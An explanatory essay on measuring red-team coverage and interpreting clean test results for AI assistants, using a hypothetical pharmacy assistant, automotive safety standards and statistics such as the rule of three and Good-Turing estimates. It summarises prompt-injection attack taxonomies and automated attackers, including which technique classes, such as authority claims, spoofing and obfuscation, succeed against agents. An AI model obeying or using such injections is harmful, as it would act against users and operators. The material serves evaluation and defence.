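Safety engineers try not to rely on whichever hazards come to mind. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they consider four ways each action a system can perform could be unsafe. The system might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) included an annex on STPA in its draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

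For the pharmacy assistant's action of ordering a refill, the method might produce these hazards:

- The assistant doesn't place an order, and a patient runs out of insulin.
- It places an order when the same medicine is already on its way under another name.
- It orders a controlled drug too early.
- It keeps renewing a prescription after the doctor has stopped the medicine.

Only the early refill was clearly on the developers' list of ten. The method doesn't guarantee finding the other three, because someone still has to think of the circumstances in which an order would be wrong. A pharmacist might think of duplicate refills, which a programmer might overlook.

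The published standard (ISO, 2022) distinguishes a hazard from the circumstances that set it off. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is called the triggering condition. The weakness it exposes is called a functional insufficiency, which can be a technical limitation or a gap in the specification. For the pharmacy, the triggering condition is a customer who has one medicine under two names, and the insufficiency is a specification that doesn't mention duplicates.

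A useful coverage list includes triggering conditions as well as hazards. If the developers added only "duplicate supply" to their list, a generator could write 100 conversations in which a customer asks twice for the same brand. The assistant might refuse every time and still fail when the names differ.

### Scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
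| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a test generator that can help by producing layouts for a simulator. A layout counts as an Area 3 scenario if it makes the vehicle violate a safety boundary. Safety engineers can then treat it as a known hazard in Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. The pharmacy's duplicate refill would likewise move to Area 2 once a tester or customer had revealed it, and to Area 1 once it was successfully fixed.

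The standard requires engineers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) meets criteria they set in advance, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. They don't have to list every such scenario, which would be impossible. ISO's examples of criteria include an accident rate derived from traffic statistics and an endurance run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour. The manufacturer also has to monitor the vehicles after release, partly to check that its risk estimate was right. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

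An endurance run can find hazards missing from the list because real traffic includes situations that nobody wrote down. The pharmacy could also find missing hazards through a trial period in which a pharmacist approves every order. Among several thousand customers, a few would probably have the same medicine under two names.

The trial would be much less likely to reveal the letter with hidden instructions. Few ordinary customers would try this, whereas an attacker who knew it worked would do it repeatedly. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and ISO refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks on vehicles. A red team also needs a list of attack techniques, because how often a technique occurs in everyday use is a poor guide to the risk from someone who uses it deliberately.

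### Coverage of operating conditions

A hazard may appear only under certain conditions. ISO defines a driving system's operational design domain as the specific conditions under which the system is designed to function. For instance, a lane-keeping system's domain might be dry, marked highways at certain speeds.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the same idea in its guidance on machine learning. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must define a domain for the part of the aircraft system that contains the trained model. Under two of EASA's objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, they must show that the data are representative and that verification is complete across the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants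 evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with any number of dimensions, and check each box.

Dividing operating conditions into bands and checking every combination works well with a few dimensions. If a collision-avoidance system depends on altitude, distance and closing speed, and engineers divide each into ten bands, they have 1,000 combinations to check, but with ten such dimensions they would have ten billion.

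*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls data complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if they follow the distribution that the domain prescribes. Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's customers write in English and 1% in Tagalog. A suite with 100 conversations in each of eight languages covers every language but isn't representative. A random sample of 800 customer conversations is representative but would include only about eight in Tagalog.

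Representative tests are better for estimating how often the assistant will fail in everyday use, while tests that cover the range of conditions are better for finding a weakness that affects a small group or that an attacker could exploit. Most existing research addresses completeness, and according to the collision-avoidance paper, there is still no comprehensive process that satisfies both of EASA's demands. EASA is also still developing its rules, and has proposed new detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

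The pharmacy's developers can easily list languages and input channels, but a customer's wording doesn't divide into natural bands the way altitude does.

### Covering 4,800 combinations with 120 tests

Suppose the chain replaces its earlier grid with a larger one. It keeps the ten hazards and adds 12 attack techniques, eight languages and five tool set-ups, such as one where the assistant can read uploads but not place orders. That makes 10 × 12 × 8 × 5 = 4,800 combinations.

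Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Each test has one hazard, one technique, one language and one tool set-up, so it covers six pairs at once. The grid contains 446 pairs:

(10 × 12) + (10 × 8) + (10 × 5) + (12 × 8) + (12 × 5) + (8 × 5) = 446

At least 120 tests are necessary because there are 120 pairs of a hazard and a technique, and each test covers only one. In this case, 120 are also enough. With the hazards numbered *h* = 0 to 9 and the techniques numbered *t* = 0 to 11, the test for each pair uses language number (*h* + *t*) mod 8 and tool set-up number (*h* + 2*t*) mod 5, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Together, these tests cover all 446 pairs.

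The smaller test set can miss flaws that depend on a specific combination of hazard, technique and language. For example, the assistant might give an adult dose for a child only when the request uses one particular technique and is in Tagalog. The 120 tests cover only 120 of the grid's 960 combinations, so they have a one-in-eight chance of finding this flaw. Covering every combination would take at least 960 tests.

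Automation gives developers less need to limit how many combinations they test. Fifty attempts at each of the 4,800 combinations would total 240,000 attempts. In one experiment, *AutoPI* reports 305,400 attempts against a mid-sized open model, which took about 96 GPU-hours. Testing a large commercial model would cost more, but a grid of this size is feasible. Adding five age bands and 300 medicines would bring the total to 7.2 million combinations, and the developers would again have to limit how many they test.

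Without a grid, a generator may keep producing similar attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes attacks on personal assistants with long-term memory, and reports that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy. The system therefore counts the samples it has collected for each combination and directs the generator towards neglected ones. Nine risks, 12 strategies, two stages of attack and five places to plant instructions give 1,080 combinations. The finished benchmark has 330 cases, so it can include at most 31% of them.

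### Sorting prompt injections by how they work

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can write about 10^250 different sequences of 50 tokens, so testers can only hope to cover kinds of attack. They therefore need a source from which to draw a list of techniques like the pharmacy's 12.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and set aside where the attacker plants it and what the attacker wants. They reason that a model makes several decisions before it acts on an instruction, such as who wrote the text and whether there is a reason to comply. Each class of attack in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, interferes with one of these decisions. The version that AutoPI uses has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques:

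| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source (structural spoofing) | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a defence can read the text (obfuscation) | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply (social engineering) | 7 | 32 |
| The supposed situation (scenario framing) | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response (output coercion) | 3 | 18 |

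Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them using six classes of attack. Benchmarks commonly used to test agents' defences contain only two to four of these classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in a contest where people attacked a live defence than they are in the benchmarks.

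The taxonomy is based on an argument about how models process text, which gives more reason to expect broad coverage than a list of observed attacks would. Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless present the six classes as an approximation and their coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

### Breaking a system often and breaking it in different ways

AutoPI, which the same two researchers presented in November 2026, searches for successful attacks by working through the taxonomy. For each scenario, it starts with the benchmark's own fixed attack. One model then writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in turn. If none works, it makes up to three more attempts at each, using a second model's diagnosis of the failure. This allows up to 1 + (132 × 4) = 529 attempts per scenario.

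The researchers compared this sweep with a narrower strategy that keeps rewriting the benchmark's fixed attack. They also ran two published attackers, PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill (CtH), which learns by reinforcement. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on the 949 scenarios of the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
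| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but used far fewer techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who saw only the 84.1% figure might assume CtH had explored the model's weaknesses most thoroughly. The percentages come from runs that used roughly equal amounts of computing, but the technique counts for the two published attackers come from longer runs, which favours them. Attackers with more successes also have more chances to show a new technique. In samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead was smaller, with an average of 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH.

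He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, found the same tension inside a single system. ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, injection method and place where the attacker plants the text. One of its components explores untried combinations, and another exploits promising ones by repairing and extending attacks. The researchers ran each component alone and then both together:

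| Search | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiting search succeeded more often than the exploring one but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities, partly because it could work only on candidates from an initial analysis of the agent's tools. The combined search had the highest success rate and found the most distinct vulnerabilities, so the two measures don't have to conflict.

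The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. Of three defences that He and colleagues tried on AgentDojo, PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON eliminated more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to *AutoPI*. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

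### Why missing a class overstates robustness

*AutoPI* contains a short argument for covering every class. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a best-effort attacker who may use only class *c*. Let *C* be the set of all classes and *S* the classes that a campaign tests. Then:

min(R_c for c in S) ≥ min(R_c for c in C)

The worst result across some attack classes can't be worse than the worst result across all of them. Suppose the pharmacy assistant resists attack in 98%, 97%, 96%, 95%, 90% and 60% of scenarios across the six classes. Testing only the first four gives a worst case of 95%, but an attacker who finds the sixth class will succeed in 40% of scenarios.

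The inequality assumes that the campaign attacks each class as well as anyone could. Real campaigns fall short, so their measured survival rates can be too high even for the classes they include. In a Google DeepMind test that *AutoPI* cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could also use that technique but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly, so marking a class as covered doesn't establish that the campaign tested it well.

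### Success coverage and attempt coverage

The technique counts for AutoPI and ASPIRE measure success coverage, which is the share of listed hazards or techniques for which at least one attack succeeded. Attempt coverage is the share that testers tried with a stated effort, whether or not anything failed. For a list of *K* entries, where entry *i* receives *n_i* valid attempts and *s_i* of them succeed:

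Success coverage = (number of entries with s_i ≥ 1) / K

Attempt coverage at effort m = (number of entries with n_i ≥ m) / K

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses its 120 pairs of hazard and technique as the list and sets the effort at 50 attempts per pair. It runs a campaign, fixes the flaws and runs the campaign again. A competitor tests an equally safe assistant but tries only 12 of the pairs:

| Campaign | Pairs tried | Pairs with a success | Attempt coverage | Success coverage |
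| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy, before fixes | 120 | 36 | 100% | 30% |
| Pharmacy, after fixes | 120 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Competitor | 12 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

Neither the pharmacy's second campaign nor the competitor's campaign found any failures, so success coverage is zero for both and only attempt coverage distinguishes them.

AutoPI's results show how success coverage falls as the target gets safer. It succeeded with 31 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, where it broke six of 97 scenarios. The second test had fewer scenarios and a stricter rule for counting techniques, which explains some of the drop. But the attacker worked from the same 132 sub-techniques both times, so the lower figure is not a sign of careless testing.

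Other published metrics have the same property. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, divide harmful requests into 14 policy categories and eight languages, which gives 112 cells. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for each cell, and the cell counts as covered if more than 1,000 distinct prompts succeed:

Coverage = (number of cells with more than 1,000 distinct successes) / 112

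Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score means either a better attacker or a less safe model. The threshold can also make the score misleading as a measure of safety. Coverage would be zero even for a model that produced harmful answers to 900 distinct prompts in every cell, a total of 100,800 failures.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats coverage as a condition that the set of attacks must satisfy, and defines it as the share of six threat categories in which at least one prompt scores above a detection threshold. The stated purpose is to prevent blind spots, and the method reached all six categories on GPT-OSS-20B. However, even a perfect attacker couldn't achieve full coverage against a model with no flaw in one of the categories.

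These metrics suit their intended purposes. A developer who wants varied attacks for training needs attacks that work, and success coverage is a fair way to compare several attackers on the same target. It is misleading only when used as evidence about a system that passed.

"Coverage" can mean different things even within one line of research. Damianakis and Psounis write that benchmarks cover two to four classes, meaning that the benchmarks contain attacks from those classes, but they also write that AutoPI covers 31 techniques, meaning that 31 techniques worked.

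Attempt coverage is closer to structural coverage in aviation. A test can cover a line of code whether the test passes or fails, so a correct program can reach 100% coverage. ASPIRE's vulnerability map similarly separates combinations that the attacker tried without success from those it never tried, but He and colleagues don't treat the failed attempts as proof of security.

### How much effort counts as trying

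Unlike a line of code, which either runs or doesn't, an attack technique can be tried badly. A single clumsy attempt at social engineering in Tagalog would mark that cell of the pharmacy's grid as covered but provide almost no information about how the system handles such attacks.

After its first pass against Qwen3.6-35B, with one attempt per sub-technique, AutoPI had broken 24.4% of scenarios using 26 techniques. After the extra attempts, it had broken 42.9% using 31. Testers who stopped after the first pass could have claimed full attempt coverage at one attempt per sub-technique in every unbroken scenario, but they would have listed as failures five techniques that later succeeded.

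The number of attempts doesn't adequately describe effort, because attempts can differ greatly in the computing they use. An AutoPI attempt took about 0.6 GPU-seconds on average, and a PIMiner attempt about 14, mainly because PIMiner's attacker writes around 10,000 tokens each time. A useful statement of effort would give the attacker model, the number of attempts, the computing used and whether the attacker could learn from its failures.

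Some planned attempts may also never run. On a second benchmark, AutoPI's generator refused to write text for some of the attackers' goals and produced no usable text for 24% of the sweep attempts. Scenarios that no attack broke received 378 attempts on average instead of 529. If the pharmacy's generator refused to write requests for controlled drugs, a report based on the plan would show those cells as covered even though nobody had tested them.

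AutoPI also leaves gaps by stopping early. To save money, it moves on after its first success in a scenario and never tries the remaining sub-techniques there. Most obfuscation techniques come near the end of its order, so the results probably understate how many of them work. Early stopping doesn't affect scenarios where every attack fails, because the attacker uses its whole budget. In a campaign with no successful attacks, the main risks are that the attacker refused to attack or made only weak attempts.

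### Hazards outside the grid

All 4,800 of the pharmacy's combinations use one of the original ten hazards, so even full attempt coverage would leave duplicate refills untested. A more detailed attack taxonomy wouldn't help, even if PIAtlas listed every way to write an injection, because duplicate refills require no attack. Reports of attempt coverage should therefore identify the list and version used. AutoPI's list already differs from the published taxonomy by one sub-technique, because AutoPI had to add an entry for a technique that had none.

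Testers can look for omissions by working without the list for part of the campaign. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found that several methods that rewrite a starting set of harmful requests produce prompts close in meaning to that set. They instead gave their generator descriptions of different people and had it write requests from each person's point of view, which produced more varied results. The models are now old, and different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different hazard. But a generator given a description of a carer collecting medicines for two elderly parents might well produce the duplicate refill.

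The developers could then try to place each new failure in the grid. If 20 failures all fit existing cells, the developers have some reason to think the list is fairly broad. If six of them fit nowhere, the list is incomplete, even if attempt coverage is 100%.

### Differences within a cell

A grid also treats each cell as one thing to test, although the system may respond differently to different inputs in the same cell. Fifty conversations about warfarin and aspirin would complete the pharmacy's cell for drug interactions without testing any other pair of drugs.

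*When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four, so one hazard entry called "sensor noise" hid several different limits. The paper also notes that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in a vehicle's path but carry different risks, if the failures from one are concentrated among the severe cases.

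Testers can divide a cell into smaller ones, but the number of cells grows quickly. Real injections often combine techniques, and the median template in PIAtlas's curated data uses three. AutoPI's sweep targets only one sub-technique at a time. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs, 374,660 sets of three, and more than six billion sets of six. Covering every sub-technique individually leaves nearly all of these combinations untested.

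It makes sense to divide cells where specialists expect behaviour to vary. A pharmacist could split the interaction cell by how dangerous the interaction is and by whether the customer names both drugs in one message. Within each smaller cell, selecting drugs at random from the pharmacy's catalogue would keep the generator from repeating the same example.

### Who labels the attempts

Someone also has to decide which cell each attempt belongs to. The simplest way is to go by the instruction given to the generator, but generators don't always follow instructions. *AutoPI* checked 132 successful attacks from the sweep and found that only 73% contained the intended sub-technique, while 85% contained the intended class. It labelled only successes, so the rate among failed attempts could be higher or lower. If it was similar, a cell with 50 planned attempts might contain fewer than 40 that used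 the intended sub-technique.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times for the published counts, without being told which attacker wrote the text or what the attacker intended. A label usually counted if two of the three readings agreed. Judged against an author's decisions on disputed labels in a small calibration set, about 11% of the sub-technique labels from a single reading were wrong (precision 0.89), and a single reading missed about 13% of the labels it should have given (recall 0.87).

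The labelling model's safety filter also blocked 5.2% of the calls, so the researchers had to exclude 10% of the scenarios PIMiner broke on AgentDojo and 5% of those CtH broke. Such a filter is most likely to remove the texts that look most dangerous, which a safety team would most want to keep.

The generator and the labeller were different models from different companies, which reduces the chance that they made the same mistakes. But both used the PIAtlas taxonomy, so if an attack used a technique missing from it, the labeller could only choose the nearest entry or leave the technique out. The researchers recognised this circularity and also measured the variety of the attacks without using the taxonomy. In equal-sized samples from all the broken scenarios, AutoPI's and PIMiner's attacks were about equally varied according to one text-comparison model, and PIMiner's were more varied according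 to another. On the scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack couldn't break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied according to both models. AutoPI's advantage in variety therefore depends partly on the choice of measure and scenarios.

The worst arrangement for the pharmacy would be for one model to write the conversations, label them and judge the answers, because it could make the same mistake at every step. A pharmacist who read a random sample from each hazard, without seeing the labels, could estimate how many conversations were in the wrong cell and notice when a cell repeated the same case.

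## How much a clean result proves

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes all 1,000 test conversations. Its developers can calculate how often it might still fail, provided that the conversations are independent, resemble the ones customers will have, and are scored by a judge that notices every failure. Real campaigns rarely meet all these conditions, and a clean result is weaker evidence for each one they miss.

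### The rule of three

If the assistant fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, its chance of passing *n* independent conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. It would pass 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 tries.

Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time:

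(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three. For 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%.

A rate of 0.3% could still be a serious problem. If the pharmacy handles 20,000 conversations a week, 60 of them would fail. The 0.3% bound applies to all ten hazards together. Each hazard has only 100 conversations, so the bound for early refills alone is 3%. If the judge model detects only half of the failures, both bounds double.

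### Choosing between two failure rates

The rule of three doesn't tell the developers how far to change their minds. For that they need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a clean run of n independent prompts and two possible failure rates, it is:

Λ = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 means the developers should divide their odds on the higher rate by ten.

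Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, applies this formula to AI safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run on AdvBench multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77. Developers who started with even odds would lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 458 prompts is enough to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten.

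The formula is simple enough to check with a calculator, and these figures are correct. The table extends them to the pharmacy's 1,000 conversations:

| Harm rates compared | Odds divided by, 520 clean prompts | Odds divided by, 1,000 clean prompts | Prompts for a tenfold change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 | 154 | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.30 | 1.65 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 46,049 |

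In these benchmark examples, Kaur compares each rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. Other comparisons give different ratios. For 520 clean prompts, comparing a 0.1% rate of harm with 0.05% gives a ratio of 0.77, while comparing it with zero gives 0.59.

Kaur's claim that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure also needs some care. With 520 prompts, a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures on average, and a 0.5% rate two or three. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, and a clean run favours it more strongly. If the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of 1.5.

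How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the developers start with even odds that theirs is unsafe. Those odds should fall a hundredfold before they release it. That takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe assistant fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, and 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

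For any testing budget, one result can shift the odds only by a limited amount, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds on the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that, for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

### Attack success and discrimination

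The same reasoning applies to a whole red-team campaign. The two rates become the probability that the campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system and the probability that it reports one in an acceptably safe system. The table uses invented probabilities that Kaur gives as illustrations:

| Campaign | Finds a failure in an unsafe system | Reports a failure in a safe system | A clean campaign divides the odds by |
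| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| B | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three campaigns are equally good at breaking an unsafe system, so their attack success rates against one would look the same. But a clean result from campaign C is no evidence that the system is safe. C might use a judge that flags any answer containing a dose. It would then nearly always report a failure, even for a safe system, and a rare clean result would be due to chance.

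Five clean runs of campaign B would divide the odds by only 7.6, less than a single clean run of campaign A would. A table caption in Kaur's paper overstates this difference as two orders of magnitude. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of campaign A provides about 5.4 times as much evidence as one of campaign B, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the testers draw from, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

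To use this formula, developers need to know both probabilities. They can estimate the first by running the campaign on a system with known flaws. They also need to count campaigns correctly. A security tester who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one campaign. To get independent results, the pharmacy would have to start again with a different tester who knew nothing about the first attempt.

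### Conversations that resemble each other

Test generators often reuse material. Suppose a pharmacist reads the 1,000 conversations and finds only 50 different situations, each reworded 20 times. If the assistant handles one wording of a situation correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later wordings add less information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if each group passes or fails as a whole. For groups of size m, the effective sample size is:

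n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95 independent ones. Putting 95 into the rule of three raises the bound from 0.3% to about 3%.

That figure is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in this kind of bound, because the formula describes how much an average varies, not how likely it is that nothing fails. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between groups. It gives a bound of about 1.7% for the pharmacy's numbers, still more than five times the original 0.3%. For a single hazard with five groups of 20, the beta-binomial bound is about 16%, up from 3%.

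The developers can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every group has the same result. They could estimate it by running the conversations on a faulty copy of the assistant and checking whether failures cluster in particular groups. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count 50 conversations, which gives a bound of about 6%.

Published results often omit the information readers need for these calculations. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four, about half of the responses were bad. As Kaur points out, readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is the one that matters to someone using the model.

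### Kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet

When a campaign does find failures, developers can use them to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose a red team reports 200 failures and sorts them into kinds, and 14 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next failure has a 14/200 = 7% chance of being a new kind.

To see why, we can pick one of the 200 failures at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been a new kind of failure only if none of the others was of the same kind, which is true of 14 of the 200.

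The estimate applies to the next failure and doesn't show how many kinds are still to be found. The missing 7% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they often use a separate formula to estimate how many remain. If 14 kinds appeared once and seven appeared twice, the formula gives an estimate of at least 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 more kinds.

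*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes and security flaws. It treats each input as an animal caught in a survey, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the animal's species. The estimates were reasonably accurate in tests on six open-source programs with AFL, a popular fuzzer, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones did, which breaks the assumption of independent sampling, but the resulting bias shrank as the campaigns went on.

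The method also works for a campaign with no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would be a new species. If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 50 paths have each appeared only once, the bound is 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000.

For independent inputs, the rule of three would give a much smaller bound, 3 in 10 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop testing. According to Böhme, Google's fuzzing service gave each project roughly the same amount of time, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours and others kept finding new behaviour for days. A pharmacy that sorted its clean conversations by situation could similarly check whether its generator was still producing new situations.

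### What the generator never produces

Böhme limits the method to species "within the fuzzer's search space". The mathematics shows why. The quantity that Good-Turing estimates is called the missing mass, which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) defines as the total probability of every kind that hasn't appeared:

Missing mass = sum of p(k) over all kinds k that have appeared zero times

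Here p(k) is the probability that the generator produces kind k on its next attempt. If the generator can never produce a kind, p(k) is zero and that kind adds nothing to the sum.

The pharmacy's generator writes conversations about one prescription at a time, so it can't produce a duplicate refill. If the developers run it until every kind of situation it has produced has appeared at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate will be 0%. That would be a reasonable estimate for this generator, but the assistant would still order the same medicine twice. Similarly, an ecologist who sets traps only during the day would miss insects that fly only at night.

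The rule of three also bounds the failure rate only for the kind of conversation the generator writes, unless there is some reason to think other kinds are similar. Kaur compared the text of two safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real messages from chatbot users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the users' messages. The messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

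This blind spot limits what a clean result can prove, however many tests the developers run. Suppose they think that, if the assistant has a dangerous flaw, there is a 30% chance that the generator can't produce any conversation that triggers it. A flawed assistant would then pass every test at least 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.3. Developers who started with even odds of a flaw would still have to put the chance at 23% or more after a million clean conversations.

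More conversations from the same generator can't reduce the 30%. The developers would need evidence about what the generator can produce, such as its attempt coverage of a hazard list written by others.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another run.

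Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, a judge model marked 1.6% of the answers as harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, the judge marked at least one as harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Judge errors could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average would flag at least one in 63% of batches of 10,000 safe answers.

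Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers also used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

Estimated harm rate = average of [h × (probability from the original model / probability from the altered model)]

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance of that answer has a weight of 0.0005. The average is then 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.01%, the original model's rate. The researchers could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but they needed access to the model's weights, which the pharmacy chain doesn't have.

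Their results also show that a model's response to one prompt can be a poor guide to its response to another with the same meaning. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million. For one rewording of the request, the chance was 19%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developers tested. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and extrapolates from how the highest values change as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further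 tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developers would have a warning even if they had never seen a harmful answer.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't forecast the effect of a new kind of attack or a new use of the model.

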